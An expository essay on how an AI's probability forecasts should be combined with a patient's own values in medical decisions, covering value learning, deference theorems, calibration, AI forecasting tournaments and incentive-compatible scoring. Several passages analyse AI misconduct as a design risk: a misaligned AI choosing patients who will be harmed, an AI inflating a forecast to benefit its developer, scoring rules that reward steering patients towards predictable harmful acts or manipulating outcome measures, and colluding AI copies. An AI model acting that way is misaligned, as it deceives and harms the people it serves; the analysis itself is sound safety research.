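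Keeping both explanations open also gives the AI a reason to consult her about the second treatment. Her average value for living untreated is now 0.825, so treating her without asking, at 0.85, looks slightly better than leaving her untreated. But if the AI offers her the treatment and she believes its forecast, she will refuse if her value is 0.95 and accept if it is 0.7, for an average result of 0.9. An AI that was certain her value was 0.95 would expect to gain nothing by asking. In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, a robot that kept only its best estimate of a human's utilities, based on 30 error-prone choices, never deferred to the human, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

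De Font-Reaulx also argues that value-learning systems often record the wrong thing. Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu, but a system that learns only from her behaviour may record that she likes being vaccinated. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome as its value for its own sake plus the difference she believes it makes to other things she values. Suppose flu would lose her 10 units of utility, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Vaccination is then worth 1.5 units to her. An AI that knows this year's vaccine cuts the risk only to 15 per cent can correct that value to 0.5 if it has stored her dislike of flu. If it has stored the 1.5 as a taste, it will go on using her forecast.

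Storing aims instead of means also lets an AI predict preferences that a person has never had a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx has never fled from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows that he values his health can guess how he would feel about one. His proposal is a philosophical argument with a formula, and he doesn't test it on data. He leaves open what an AI should do when it finds that someone wants something only because of a false belief, such as wanting to smoke because they think it's harmless.

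### Learning preferences between acts instead

Benavoli and colleagues have their robot learn how a person values whole acts, without separating her probabilities from her utilities. They object that modelling the two separately assumes in advance that her beliefs and tastes are independent. If her choices fit the expected-utility formula, what the robot learns can still take that form, but the designers don't impose it.

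They use this to answer an objection by Garber and colleagues, who showed that the safety guarantees of assistance games fail when the AI and the human have different beliefs about the world. Benavoli and colleagues attribute this failure to the independence assumption, which lets the AI form its own beliefs and then treat the human's preferences as evidence only of her tastes, which is how the patient's 0.7 became 0.95.

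They are right about the source of the error. But a ranking that already reflects her probability of 0.6 doesn't show what she would choose at 0.9, so their robot could not use a better forecast on her behalf. Their method also learns only how she ranks the acts, which is enough to pick her favourite but not to recalculate expected utilities with new probabilities. Their approach therefore replaces the combined decision instead of supplying its inputs. They leave conflicts caused by different beliefs to future work on how the human and the AI could decide as a coalition.

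Their other warning applies to interviews as well as observed behaviour. The patient may care about both surviving and being able to walk without having a fixed rate of exchange between them. If a questionnaire forces her to choose, she may pick surgery on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday. A learning system that assumes a single utility scale will classify her as error-prone, although she has made no mistake, and a robot that is certain of her utilities will then not defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say they cannot compare the options. They note that developers usually don't allow this answer when collecting human preferences to train language models.

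### Clinical trials with patients' own utilities

Doctors were combining published probabilities with patients' values long before AI systems could supply the probabilities. One of the larger tests was the DiAMOND trial of women who had already had a caesarean and were choosing how to give birth again. *The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery, 2004) reports that caesareans rose from 9 per cent of UK deliveries in 1980 to over 21 per cent in 2001. National guidance was that the decision should take account of the mother's preferences.

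Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues (2007), in *Two decision aids for mode of delivery*, randomised 742 women at four maternity units in south-west England and Scotland. One group received usual care, a second also used a computer programme that gave information, and a third used a computerised decision analysis. In the decision-analysis group, 37 per cent gave birth vaginally, compared with 30 per cent under usual care. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.42, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.94 to 2.14, so the difference could be due to chance. The rate in the information group was about the same as under usual care. If the effect is real, working through the values and the calculation may have changed something that information alone did not.

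These figures don't show how many women followed the computed advice, because a woman who plans a vaginal birth as the analysis recommended may still need an emergency caesarean, and one who ignores the advice may give birth vaginally anyway. The trial is evidence that decision analysis may influence what happens to patients, but it is little evidence of whether patients accept an option calculated from their own utilities.

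A trial in north-east England could have tested that more directly. Its patients had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. Anticoagulants such as warfarin reduce the risk by about 65 per cent in suitable patients but make major bleeding more likely, according to the *Systematic Review of Patient Decision Aids for Stroke Prevention Therapy*. The better treatment for a patient can therefore depend on how they weigh a stroke against a bleed.

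*Medical communication and technology*, a study of video recordings from the trial, describes three arms. In the "explicit" arm, patients valued the relevant health states by standard gamble. A computer combined their answers with the medical probabilities in a Markov model, which follows a patient through possible states of health over time. Patients then saw the result. In the "implicit" arm, patients saw their individual risks and benefits without a calculation based on their values. In the third arm, a doctor gave advice from paper guidelines that the researchers had derived from the same decision analysis.

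*A patient decision aid to support shared decision-making on anti-thrombotic treatment* (Thomson, Eccles and colleagues, 2007) reports the trial's main results, which cover 109 patients over 60. It describes a trial with only two arms, a computerised decision aid and the guidelines. It gives no separate result for the explicit arm, so it doesn't show how often patients followed advice computed from their own standard gambles.

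In the remaining comparison, 4 of 16 patients not already on warfarin started it after using the decision aid, compared with 15 of 16 after a doctor applied the guidelines. The decision-aid group also felt slightly less conflicted about the decision straight afterwards. The guidelines' standard values may not have matched what these patients cared about. Alternatively, patients who saw their risks on a screen may have misjudged them, or patients in the other group may simply have done what the doctor advised. Thomson and colleagues worried that the aid had reduced the use of an effective treatment. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because the comparison included only 32 patients and there is no record of each patient's utilities to check the choices against. Newer anticoagulants have also changed the options since then, so patients today might decide differently.

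### Learning from choices or from written instructions

Ellis and Huang compared two ways of telling an AI what someone wants. They recruited American adults online in early 2026 and analysed results from 267 of them. Each person first made 13 choices between two lotteries, such as a guaranteed sum of money and a stated chance of a larger one. They then wrote a prompt explaining to an AI how to choose for them, with their earlier choices still on the screen. Afterwards they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the AI.

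For each person, the researchers set up two Claude Opus 4.5 agents, one that saw the 13 original choices and another that saw only the prompt. The agent with the choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of the new ones, and the agent with the prompt 71 per cent, a statistically reliable difference. An agent that knew nothing about the person predicted 65 per cent, so the prompts improved accuracy by about six percentage points and the choices by about nine.

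The choice-based agent did as well as the prompt-based one when given the answers to two of the harder questions. Two easy questions were not enough, probably because nearly everyone answers those the same way. A standard economic model with one fitted number for each person's aversion to risk predicted 75 per cent of the new choices, about the same as the AI given all 13 answers.

The prompts' weakness seems to come mostly from how people wrote them. When Claude wrote a prompt from a person's choices, an agent that followed it predicted 73 per cent of that person's new choices, statistically no different from the agent that saw the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and the human ones 239. People whose choices departed from expected utility theory more often, as in the common ratio effect, were harder to predict by either method. With each extra departure, accuracy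 fell by about 4.1 percentage points for the prompt-based agent and about 2.6 for the choice-based agent. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more parts to explain in a prompt, while a choice reflects all the parts at once.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of people and prompts for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. People were also poor judges of which agent would serve them better. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. A designer who lets users decide how to communicate their values should therefore check both methods against a few choices set aside for testing.

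Repeating the analysis with GPT-5.4 gave similar overall results, but when a person's choices and prompt pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49 per cent. The choice of model can therefore determine, even unintentionally, which evidence of the principal's values counts for more.

Ellis and Huang told their subjects every probability in the lotteries, much as in a standard gamble, so the subjects had no private forecasts that an AI could mistake for tastes. The results support asking a principal to make a few choices at stated odds. They don't show that an AI could learn the patient's utilities from her medical history, where it would see what she refused but not what she believed at the time.

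## Judging whether the expert's probabilities deserve deference

Interviews and past choices can reveal the patient's utilities, but the combined decision also uses the AI's probability of 0.9, and nobody has yet given her a reason to prefer it to her own 0.6. Whether she has such a reason depends on what she believes about the AI.

### Handing over every decision

Suppose an expert differs from the principal only in its beliefs, not its utilities, and she must decide whether to let it choose for her before she knows what it thinks. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) count her as deferring to the expert if, for every possible choice between acts, she expects to do at least as well by using its probabilities as by using her own. They compare this to granting someone power of attorney.

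Their theorem says what she must believe about the expert to pass that test. Let X be any quantity that has a value in each state, such as the number of years she will live or the utility of an act. E_π(X) is her own expectation of X, and E(X) is the expert's, which she doesn't yet know. She *totally trusts* the expert if

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

The principal totally trusts the expert if, for any quantity X and threshold t, learning that the expert's expectation of X is at least t would make her own expectation at least t too. This covers probabilities, since X can be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A theorem states that, with finitely many states, she would hand over every decision to the expert exactly when she totally trusts the expert.

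One half of the proof shows that if the principal doesn't totally trust the expert about some quantity X, there is a choice she shouldn't delegate to it. Suppose that on learning that the expert expects X to be at least 10, she would expect only 8. If she must choose between X and a fixed payment just under 10, the expert would take X for her whenever it expects at least 10, but in those cases she would rather have the payment. She would do better to take the payment every time than to delegate. The other half shows that if she would do worse by delegating some choice, there is a quantity about which she doesn't totally trust the expert.

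Herrmann and colleagues, who apply the theorem to AI, illustrate it with two states, a and b, that the principal considers equally likely. She can bet on either, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong.

| | If a is true | If b is true |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability for a | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expert's expected gain from betting on a | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Expert's expected gain from betting on b | −0.6 | 0.8 |
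| Result of the expert's bet | Wins 1 | Wins 1 |

The principal expects to gain 0 from either bet if she chooses for herself, but 1 if she delegates, because the expert always leans towards the truth.

She wouldn't copy the expert's figure, though. On learning that the expert's probability for a is at least 0.8, she would become certain of a. Total trust allows this because it only sets a minimum for her probability. An older principle, Reflection, tells her to adopt whatever probabilities the expert has. That fails here because the expert is unsure of its own opinions. When a is true, it still gives b a probability of 0.2, and if b were true, its probabilities would be different. Dorst and colleagues call such experts *modest*, and point out that nobody can consistently obey Reflection towards an expert who might be modest.

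An expert's opinions can also be informative but harmful to act on. In another example from Dorst and colleagues, the expert always gives the true state a probability of only 0.2, so it picks the losing bet every time. The principal could profit by betting against the expert, but she should not use its probabilities to calculate expected utilities.

A principal who trusts an expert about the probability of every event can still lose by delegating to that expert. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three states in which this happens even though the principal also trusts the expert about the probability of every event conditional on another.

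| | Principal | Expert, if 1 is true | Expert, if 2 is true | Expert, if 3 is true | Gamble pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 29 |
| Probability of state 2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −3 |
| Probability of state 3 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 | −13 |
| Expected payoff | −0.26 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |

The principal knows that the expert will accept this gamble whatever the true state is, and she expects to lose 0.26 when it does. This matters because the combined decision compares expected utilities. A patient could trust an AI about the chance of each outcome of an operation and still have a good reason not to let it weigh all the outcomes together.

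### What hearing "0.9" should change

A patient who totally trusted the AI would consent on learning that it gave the operation at least a 0.9 chance of success. She will probably hear an exact figure, though, and total trust constrains her response to exact figures less when the expert is modest, meaning uncertain what its own probabilities are. But an AI that can print its probabilities is presumably certain what they are. Totally trusting such an expert on every question amounts to Reflection, so she would adopt the 0.9 and still consent. If she believes the AI is reporting honestly and still puts the chance below 0.7, she does not totally trust it.

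Hardly anyone should trust an AI about everything, so that is no criticism of her. *Local* trust, which covers only some questions, is more realistic and is compatible with refusing. The online essay *local trust*, based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, a weather forecaster. When you learn that Alice is at least 75 per cent confident of rain, you become 75 per cent confident. When you learn that she is exactly 75 per cent confident, you become only 70 per cent confident, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still rather let her choose your bets on rain than choose them without her.

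The same thing can happen with the operation. Suppose the patient thinks of her case as a random draw from 100 similar ones and believes the following about the AI.

| AI's report | Cases | Operations that would succeed | Her estimate after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Before she hears anything, her estimate is 0.6. If she learned only that the report was 0.9 or higher, her estimate would rise to 60 out of 65, or 0.92. She also meets the condition for total trust at every other threshold, so she would let the AI make any choice that depends only on whether the operation would succeed. But if she hears exactly 0.9, her estimate is 0.67, and she refuses.

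Without the AI, she would choose to live untreated, which is worth 0.7 to her. Letting the AI decide is worth 0.845, because it would operate in 65 cases and succeed in 60. Hearing the AI's report and then deciding for herself is worth 0.85. She is right to prefer the AI's judgment to her original one, and also to overrule it in the 15 cases where it reports a probability of 0.9.

The principal doesn't trust this AI globally. If a surgeon offered the operation only to patients whose report was exactly 0.9, she would not want the AI to decide whether to accept. The timing of her consent therefore matters to a designer. Before the AI reports, she may sincerely agree to let it decide, and then sincerely object afterwards, without having changed her mind about how good it is.

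### Different values and limited tasks

The combined decision uses the patient's utilities, so the AI's own goals shouldn't matter. They can still affect the decision if they influence what the AI reports, or if it has learned her utilities wrongly, like the AI that recorded 0.95 for living untreated when the true value was 0.7.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that two conditions must hold for a principal to hand every decision to an agent whose values might differ from hers. Both concern what she would prefer and believe if she learned exactly which beliefs and utilities drove the agent's choices. Whenever she would then prefer one act to another, the agent must prefer it too. Whenever the agent considers one event more likely than another, she must then consider the first at least as likely as the second. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, and that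 the range of possible acts is rich enough. The AI that recorded 0.95 fails the first condition, because it would withhold a treatment with a 0.85 chance of success that she would want if she shared its forecast.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal who thinks rain is 50 per cent likely will face a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The agent's probability of rain will be either 0.6 or 0.4. The principal thinks the agent is badly underconfident. She is sure it will rain if the agent gives 0.6, and sure it won't if the agent gives 0.4.

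She should delegate whatever the price x is. The agent always accepts if x is below 0.4 and always declines if x is above 0.6, as she would on her own. In between, it accepts only when it will rain. At a price of 0.5, delegating is worth 0.25 to her, while choosing for herself would be worth nothing. Yet at a price of 0.9, she would disagree with the agent if she heard it report 0.6, because she would be certain of winning but it would decline.

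Delegation can make sense even if the agent sometimes chooses worse than the principal would, as long as it does well enough on average over the decisions it will probably face. Herrmann and colleagues add that these may not be the decisions she would have faced herself, because a more capable system has more options and gets into different situations. An AI that negotiates automatically might find better deals than she could or commit her to larger risks, and she can't determine which from her estimate of its accuracy.

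*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies limited delegation when nobody knows whether an AI shares the designer's aims. A treatment helps some patients and harms others, and the designer knows only the success rate in each group. The designer fixes how many people in each group receive the treatment, and the AI picks which ones. Suppose the treatment would help 40 per cent of a group, and each success counts as 1 and each harm as −1. Treating nobody scores 0. A fully informed AI that picks 40 per cent of the group scores 0.4 per person if it is aligned and treats exactly those who benefit, but −0.4 if it is misaligned and treats only people who will be harmed.

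The designer can limit the damage by restricting the AI's data, but this makes an aligned AI less useful. Fudenberg and Liang show that a cautious designer should rely on the AI only in groups whose success rate is close to the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile, because the known rate is least helpful there in deciding whom to treat. A designer who accepts more risk should also rely on the AI in groups where the answer was already clearer. This recommendation is more useful to a hospital than universal trust, although the model considers only the best and worst cases and does not account for how likely misalignment is.

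### Calibration, accuracy and evidence

Hospitals can check an AI's record, but the most familiar check, calibration, is a weak one. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a probability of 0.6 happen 60 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Accuracy* is how close its probabilities are to what happens in each case. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

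Suppose three forecasters each assess the same 100 patients, 60 of whom would recover after surgery. All the patients share our patient's utilities.

| Forecaster | Forecasts and results | Calibrated? | Brier score | Average utility, using its figures | Average utility, after correcting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 for all 100; 60 recover | Yes | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Discerning | 0.9 for 50, of whom 45 recover; 0.3 for 50, of whom 15 recover | Yes | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
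| Timid | 0.65 for 60, who all recover; 0.55 for 40, who all die | No | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives every patient the same probability. That probability is below the threshold of 0.7, so nobody has surgery. The timid forecaster separates the patients perfectly, but nobody has surgery if its probabilities are used directly, because even the patients who will recover get only 0.65. Someone who knew its record could read 0.65 as "will recover" and make better decisions than with either of the other forecasters, so its forecasts are excellent evidence even though its probabilities should not be used unadjusted.

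A patient who knew these records would totally trust all three forecasters about the operation, because she would expect to do no worse by relying on any of them than by relying on her own probability of 0.6. Total trust rules out an expected loss from delegating but doesn't guarantee an expected gain.

Dorst and colleagues also prove that a principal totally trusts an expert exactly when she expects its estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes, as with the Brier score. As in the three-state gamble, the measures must cover estimates of quantities, not just probabilities of events. A good Brier score alone isn't enough, because it is only one of these measures and may reward accuracy at probabilities that make no difference to her decision.

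Even a forecaster that is calibrated and accurate overall can be wrong about a particular patient, and she may be able to tell. Perhaps she had a dangerous reaction to an anaesthetic as a child that isn't in her records. The AI's 0.9 may be right for patients with records like hers, while her lower figure is right for her. She should tell the AI about the reaction. If it then drops to 0.6, the disagreement was about evidence and has disappeared. If it stays at 0.9 because such reactions are now easy to manage, she no longer has that reason to doubt it. How convincingly the AI argues should not count, since a system can be persuasive without being accurate.

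### How AI forecasters compare with people

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting public events. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly runs contests between a team of AI forecasting bots and a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and negative scores mean the professionals did better.

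| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), and so was the improvement since spring. The large human lead of 2025 is gone, though that doesn't prove the teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

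In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AIs had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains that parity here means the two groups' performance is statistically indistinguishable. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people, so his change of mind carries some weight.

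The patient only needs an AI whose probabilities are more accurate than her own, which on medical questions is a much lower bar than beating professional forecasters. It is harder to know whether these results carry over to her hospital. The Metaculus bot team consisted of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so a hospital that buys an ordinary system cannot assume it will perform as well as the best bots in a tournament.

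Tournament questions also differ from the patient's. One in the Metaculus Cup asked whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, whereas the patient has a conditional question, whether she will recover if she has the operation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the author expected gradual improvement but thought that AIs were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions. They wouldn't guess whether the AIs were better than an average smart person.

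Her question is also causal, because she wants to know what would happen if surgeons operated on her. If they mostly operate on people fit enough to do well, 90 per cent of those who have surgery may recover even though a frailer patient's chance is much lower. An AI could be almost perfect at predicting the results of operations that surgeons chose to perform, and still mislead her about her own chance of recovery if she had surgery.

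AI has one advantage over human experts, which is that developers can give a system only the information available at some past date, ask for forecasts, and compare them with what happened. A hospital could do this with thousands of former patients and look separately at those who resembled the current patient. The records would show only the result of the treatment each patient received, so randomised trials would still be the best evidence about the other treatments.

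### Experts with a stake in the decision

A good record is also less reassuring if the expert has something to gain from the decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain exceeds some threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

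Paying the expert for accuracy may not stop him from exaggerating. Suppose the mayor's threshold is 0.5, and the expert believes the chance is 0.45 but reports 0.51. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a false report is the square of the exaggeration, here 0.06² or 0.0036, and even a tiny kickback could be worth more than that. The penalty for a small lie is very light under such scores, but near a threshold a small lie is enough to change the decision. Similarly, an AI whose developer earns more when the hospital operates could report 0.71 instead of 0.65, get the operation approved, and barely affect its record.

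Boutilier proposes that the mayor offset the forecaster's stake in her decision. She pays him an ordinary accuracy score minus whatever he gains from the decision. If renting the hall is worth 0.2 to him, she pays him 0.2 less whenever she rents it. He then does best by telling the truth. This requires her to know what the decision is worth to him. If she knows it only roughly, she can't guarantee honesty, but Boutilier derives limits on how far his report would differ from his true probabilities and how much she could lose.

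An AI's stake is harder to estimate when nobody fully understands its goals, so one attraction of a system like Bengio's Predictor is that it is meant to have no stake.

### Paying for an honest forecast

Scoring an expert on its forecasts can also give it a stake in the decision that it didn't have before. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that after a decision, only the forecast for the chosen act can be checked. If the patient has surgery, nobody finds out how she would have fared without it. An expert scored this way may therefore want her to choose whichever act will earn it the best score.

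Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe an expert who recommends an act, forecasts its result, and receives a Brier score for the forecast. If the best act leads to several equally likely outcomes and a bad act leads to a known outcome for certain, the expert will recommend the bad act because its result is easier to predict. In the patient's case, an honest forecast of 0.9 for the operation has an expected penalty of 0.09, while recommending a treatment certain to kill her has no penalty, provided that the expert forecasts her death.

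Except in special cases, a principal who wants an expert to recommend the act that is best for her and also forecast honestly must in effect give or sell the expert shares in her results. Each share pays according to the utility she ends up with, so the expert wants her to do well.

The sale can also reveal what the expert believes. Suppose the expert can buy fractions of a share, and the price per share rises steadily from 0 to 1 as it buys up to one full share. It will buy until the price equals what it expects a share to pay. If it recommends the operation, it buys 0.9 of a share for 0.405 and expects to receive 0.81, a profit of 0.405. If it recommends no operation, it buys 0.7 of a share and expects a profit of 0.245. It therefore recommends the operation, and she can infer from the amount it buys that the expected utility is 0.9.

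But she can learn only the expected utility this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no payment rule can reward the expert for accuracy about anything else in the recommended act's results without also distorting its recommendation. This makes no difference when the only outcomes are recovery and death, because the expected utility is then the probability of recovery. It matters in the twelve-month version, where the AI gave chances of 0.5 to a full recovery, 0.4 to survival with limited walking and 0.1 to death, for an expected utility of 0.66. Chances of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25 also give 0.66, so the AI would expect the same payment for reporting those, although they make death two and a half times as likely.

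That is awkward for a design meant to keep facts and values apart. The patient wants separate probabilities so that she can check them, or change her utilities and recalculate. Shares reward the expert only for the total, and they require someone to know her utilities before the expert reports. They also give the expert an interest in how well she appears to do, which could tempt an AI to influence how her recovery is measured.

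Using several experts helps with part of the problem. *Decision Scoring Rules* warns against letting them sell shares short, since an expert who profits from the principal's misfortune has a reason to give her bad recommendations. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) pays each expert for being more accurate than the others, so that one's gain is another's loss. An expert then gains nothing by steering her towards a predictable act, because that makes the forecast equally easy for its rivals.

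In one version, the principal asks two experts about every act, averages their forecasts for each, and chooses the act with the best average. This largely restores the incentive for honesty, although forecasts for the rejected acts can still be somewhat off. To make honesty strictly the best policy for every act, the principal must commit to choosing an act on which the experts disagree whenever there is one. If honest experts agree on every act, she takes the best one. If they disagree, she may have to choose an act that both consider inferior, and no hospital could promise to choose treatments that way.

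Competition also offers less protection when the experts share a stake in the decision. Two copies of the same AI could both report 0.71 when they believe 0.65. Their identical forecasts would earn identical scores, so neither would lose to the other, and the patient would see two experts in agreement.

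## Combining the two and finding the decisions the principal rejects

Suppose the hospital knows the patient's utilities, and its AI forecasts honestly and gains nothing from her choice. The AI puts the chance of success at 0.9 and has explained why. The patient has told it everything she knew that it didn't, and she still puts the chance at 0.6. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, call this a "persistent disagreement": each party knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change its mind. Their paper is about AI systems that serve several people, but such a disagreement can also arise between an AI and the one person it serves.

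### Why any disagreement is enough

However small a persistent disagreement is, it produces some choice in which the principal rejects the combined decision. Let E be an event to which she gives probability q and the expert gives a higher probability p. Pick any number c between them, so that

q < c < p.

Suppose the principal can choose between a sure thing with utility c and a bet that yields utility 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. The bet's expected utility is q by her probabilities, which is less than c, so she prefers the sure thing. Its expected utility is p by the expert's probabilities, which is more than c, so the combined decision is to bet. If the expert's probability is the lower one, she prefers the bet and the combined decision is to decline it.

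With the principal's probability at 0.6 and the AI's at 0.9, the operation is such a choice, and living untreated is the sure thing. If the AI's probability had been 0.61, they would have disagreed about whether to take a sure thing worth 0.605. When no ordinary consequence has exactly that value, a draw from a bag with 605 winning balls out of 1,000 can replace it, since the principal and the AI would agree on the odds of winning.

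The proof doesn't show that a conflict will ever arise in practice. A patient who faces only one choice may agree with the AI about it. The result matters to a designer who wants a single rule for whatever choices come up.

Suppose the designer also wants the rule never to override the principal's ex ante preferences. If the rule calculates expected utilities from her utilities and some set of probabilities, those probabilities must be hers. If they differ from hers about any event, the same proof yields a choice in which the rule overrides her. Averaging her probability with the AI's doesn't help, because the average of 0.6 and 0.9 is 0.75, and the rule still chooses surgery. Giving the AI's figure a weight of only a tenth yields 0.63 and leaves her untreated, but the rule would still override her in any choice where the sure thing was worth between 0.6 and 0.63. Giving up expected utility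 doesn't help either, because a rule that never goes against her preferences can differ from her only where she has no preference.

The expert can therefore influence such a rule only by changing the principal's mind. If hearing the AI's 0.9 had raised her probability to 0.72, she would have agreed to the operation, but she and the AI would still have disagreed about a treatment that needed a 0.8 chance to be worthwhile. If she had trusted the AI completely, she would have adopted its 0.9, and her own calculation would have matched the combined decision every time.

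Herrmann and colleagues use similar bets to prove their theorem about handing over every decision. They offer the same prize on either of two events, so a person's choice of bet reveals which event they think is more likely. They also explain that this kind of result can require, for any two acts and any event, a third act that has the results of the first if the event happens and of the second if it doesn't. The patient would need an option such as "have the operation if it rains in Paris on Tuesday, and otherwise live untreated". No hospital offers that, so a rule for a real hospital has more room to avoid conflict than the theorem suggests.

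### Finding the disputed decisions

In a choice between acting and not acting that depends on one event, the two parties conflict whenever the principal's threshold for acting lies between their estimates, as her 0.7 does for the operation. This threshold is the *break-even probability*. If G is what she gains by acting when the event happens, and H is what she loses by acting when it doesn't, the break-even probability is

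H / (G + H).

The threshold for accepting a hypothesis had the same form. For the operation, G is 0.3 and H is 0.7.

Medicine has long used this analysis, which *The threshold model revisited* traces to Pauker and Kassirer. They asked how probable a disease must be before treating it is as good as not treating it. That probability varies widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill and needs quick action, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before giving chemotherapy to someone with a suspicious lung lesion.

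Suppose another patient puts the chance that she has a lung infection at 0.6, and the AI puts it at 0.9. Her utilities for three treatments might give these results.

| Treatment | Gain if infected | Loss if not | Break-even | Her choice | Combined decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Treat | Treat |
| Drug that can damage hearing | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Refuse | Treat |
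| Removing part of the lung | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Refuse | Refuse |

They disagree equally about the infection in every row, but they would decide differently only about the drug. The hospital can discover this without getting an exact probability from her. It can ask whether she thinks an infection is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 75 of which are red.

When a choice has more than two possible outcomes, there is no single break-even probability, and two forecasts can agree on the main probability but lead to different decisions. In the twelve-month version of the operation, the AI's forecast put full recovery at 0.5 and limited walking at 0.4, which gave surgery an expected utility of 0.66. Suppose the patient agrees that she has a 0.9 chance of surviving but puts those two results at 0.7 and 0.2, which raises the expected utility to 0.78. If living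 untreated is worth 0.7 by either forecast, she prefers surgery, but the combined decision is against it. The reliable way to find such conflicts is to calculate every option's expected utility with each party's probabilities and flag the case if the best option changes.

### What each party expects to lose

The patient would lose 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 in expected utility by refusing the operation if the AI's probability is right, and 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 by having it if her own is right. The fact that the first loss is larger isn't enough to show that she should have the operation.

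But the two losses always add up to 0.3, the gap between the estimates, and the break-even probability determines only how that total is split between them. If she had valued living untreated at 0.85, the loss from refusing would have been 0.05 by the AI's figures, and the loss from operating would have been 0.25 by hers. The comparison would then have favoured refusing, although nobody had learned anything new about the operation.

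Comparing the losses also assumes that the patient and the AI are equally good forecasters. If her brother gives the AI's forecast a weight of w and hers a weight of 1 − w, his estimate is 0.6 + 0.3w, and he favours surgery when w is more than a third. Choosing the option with the smaller loss, as in comparing 0.2 with 0.1, always gives the same answer as setting w at one half. That gives the AI's forecast too little weight if the AI has the better record, and hers too little if she knows something important that the AI can't take into account.

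You can't use the patient's own figures to argue her out of her position either. Herrmann and colleagues propose a test for delegation that weighs each possible mistake by the principal's beliefs. Once the patient has heard the AI's report and made up her mind, deciding for herself can never do worse on that test than letting the AI decide.

The losses are more useful for judging how much a disagreement matters over many decisions. If each yes-or-no choice is scaled so that G and H add up to 1, as they do for the operation, and the break-even probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the patient and the AI conflict in 30 per cent of choices. Averaged over all the choices, the loss from following her estimate, calculated with the AI's probabilities, is 0.045, which is half the square of the gap between the two estimates. The loss from following the AI's estimate, calculated with her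 probabilities, is the same.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out the general version, which the statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989. Any score that rewards honest probabilities adds up the loss from mistakes over all the thresholds, and these scores differ only in the weight they give each threshold c. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score uses a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1.

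The choice of weights matters most for rare events. Suppose the patient puts the risk of a fatal side effect at one in a thousand, and the AI puts it at one in a hundred. By the AI's probabilities, equal weights make this disagreement about 1,100 times less important than the one between 0.6 and 0.9, while the logarithmic weights make it only about 16 times less important. If the patient would refuse a drug over a risk of one in 200, equal weights would badly understate how much this disagreement matters.

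### When each party controls some of the decisions

If a designer tries to avoid these conflicts by dividing the decisions between the AI and the principal, the two can be guaranteed a combined loss when both sets of decisions depend on the same event.

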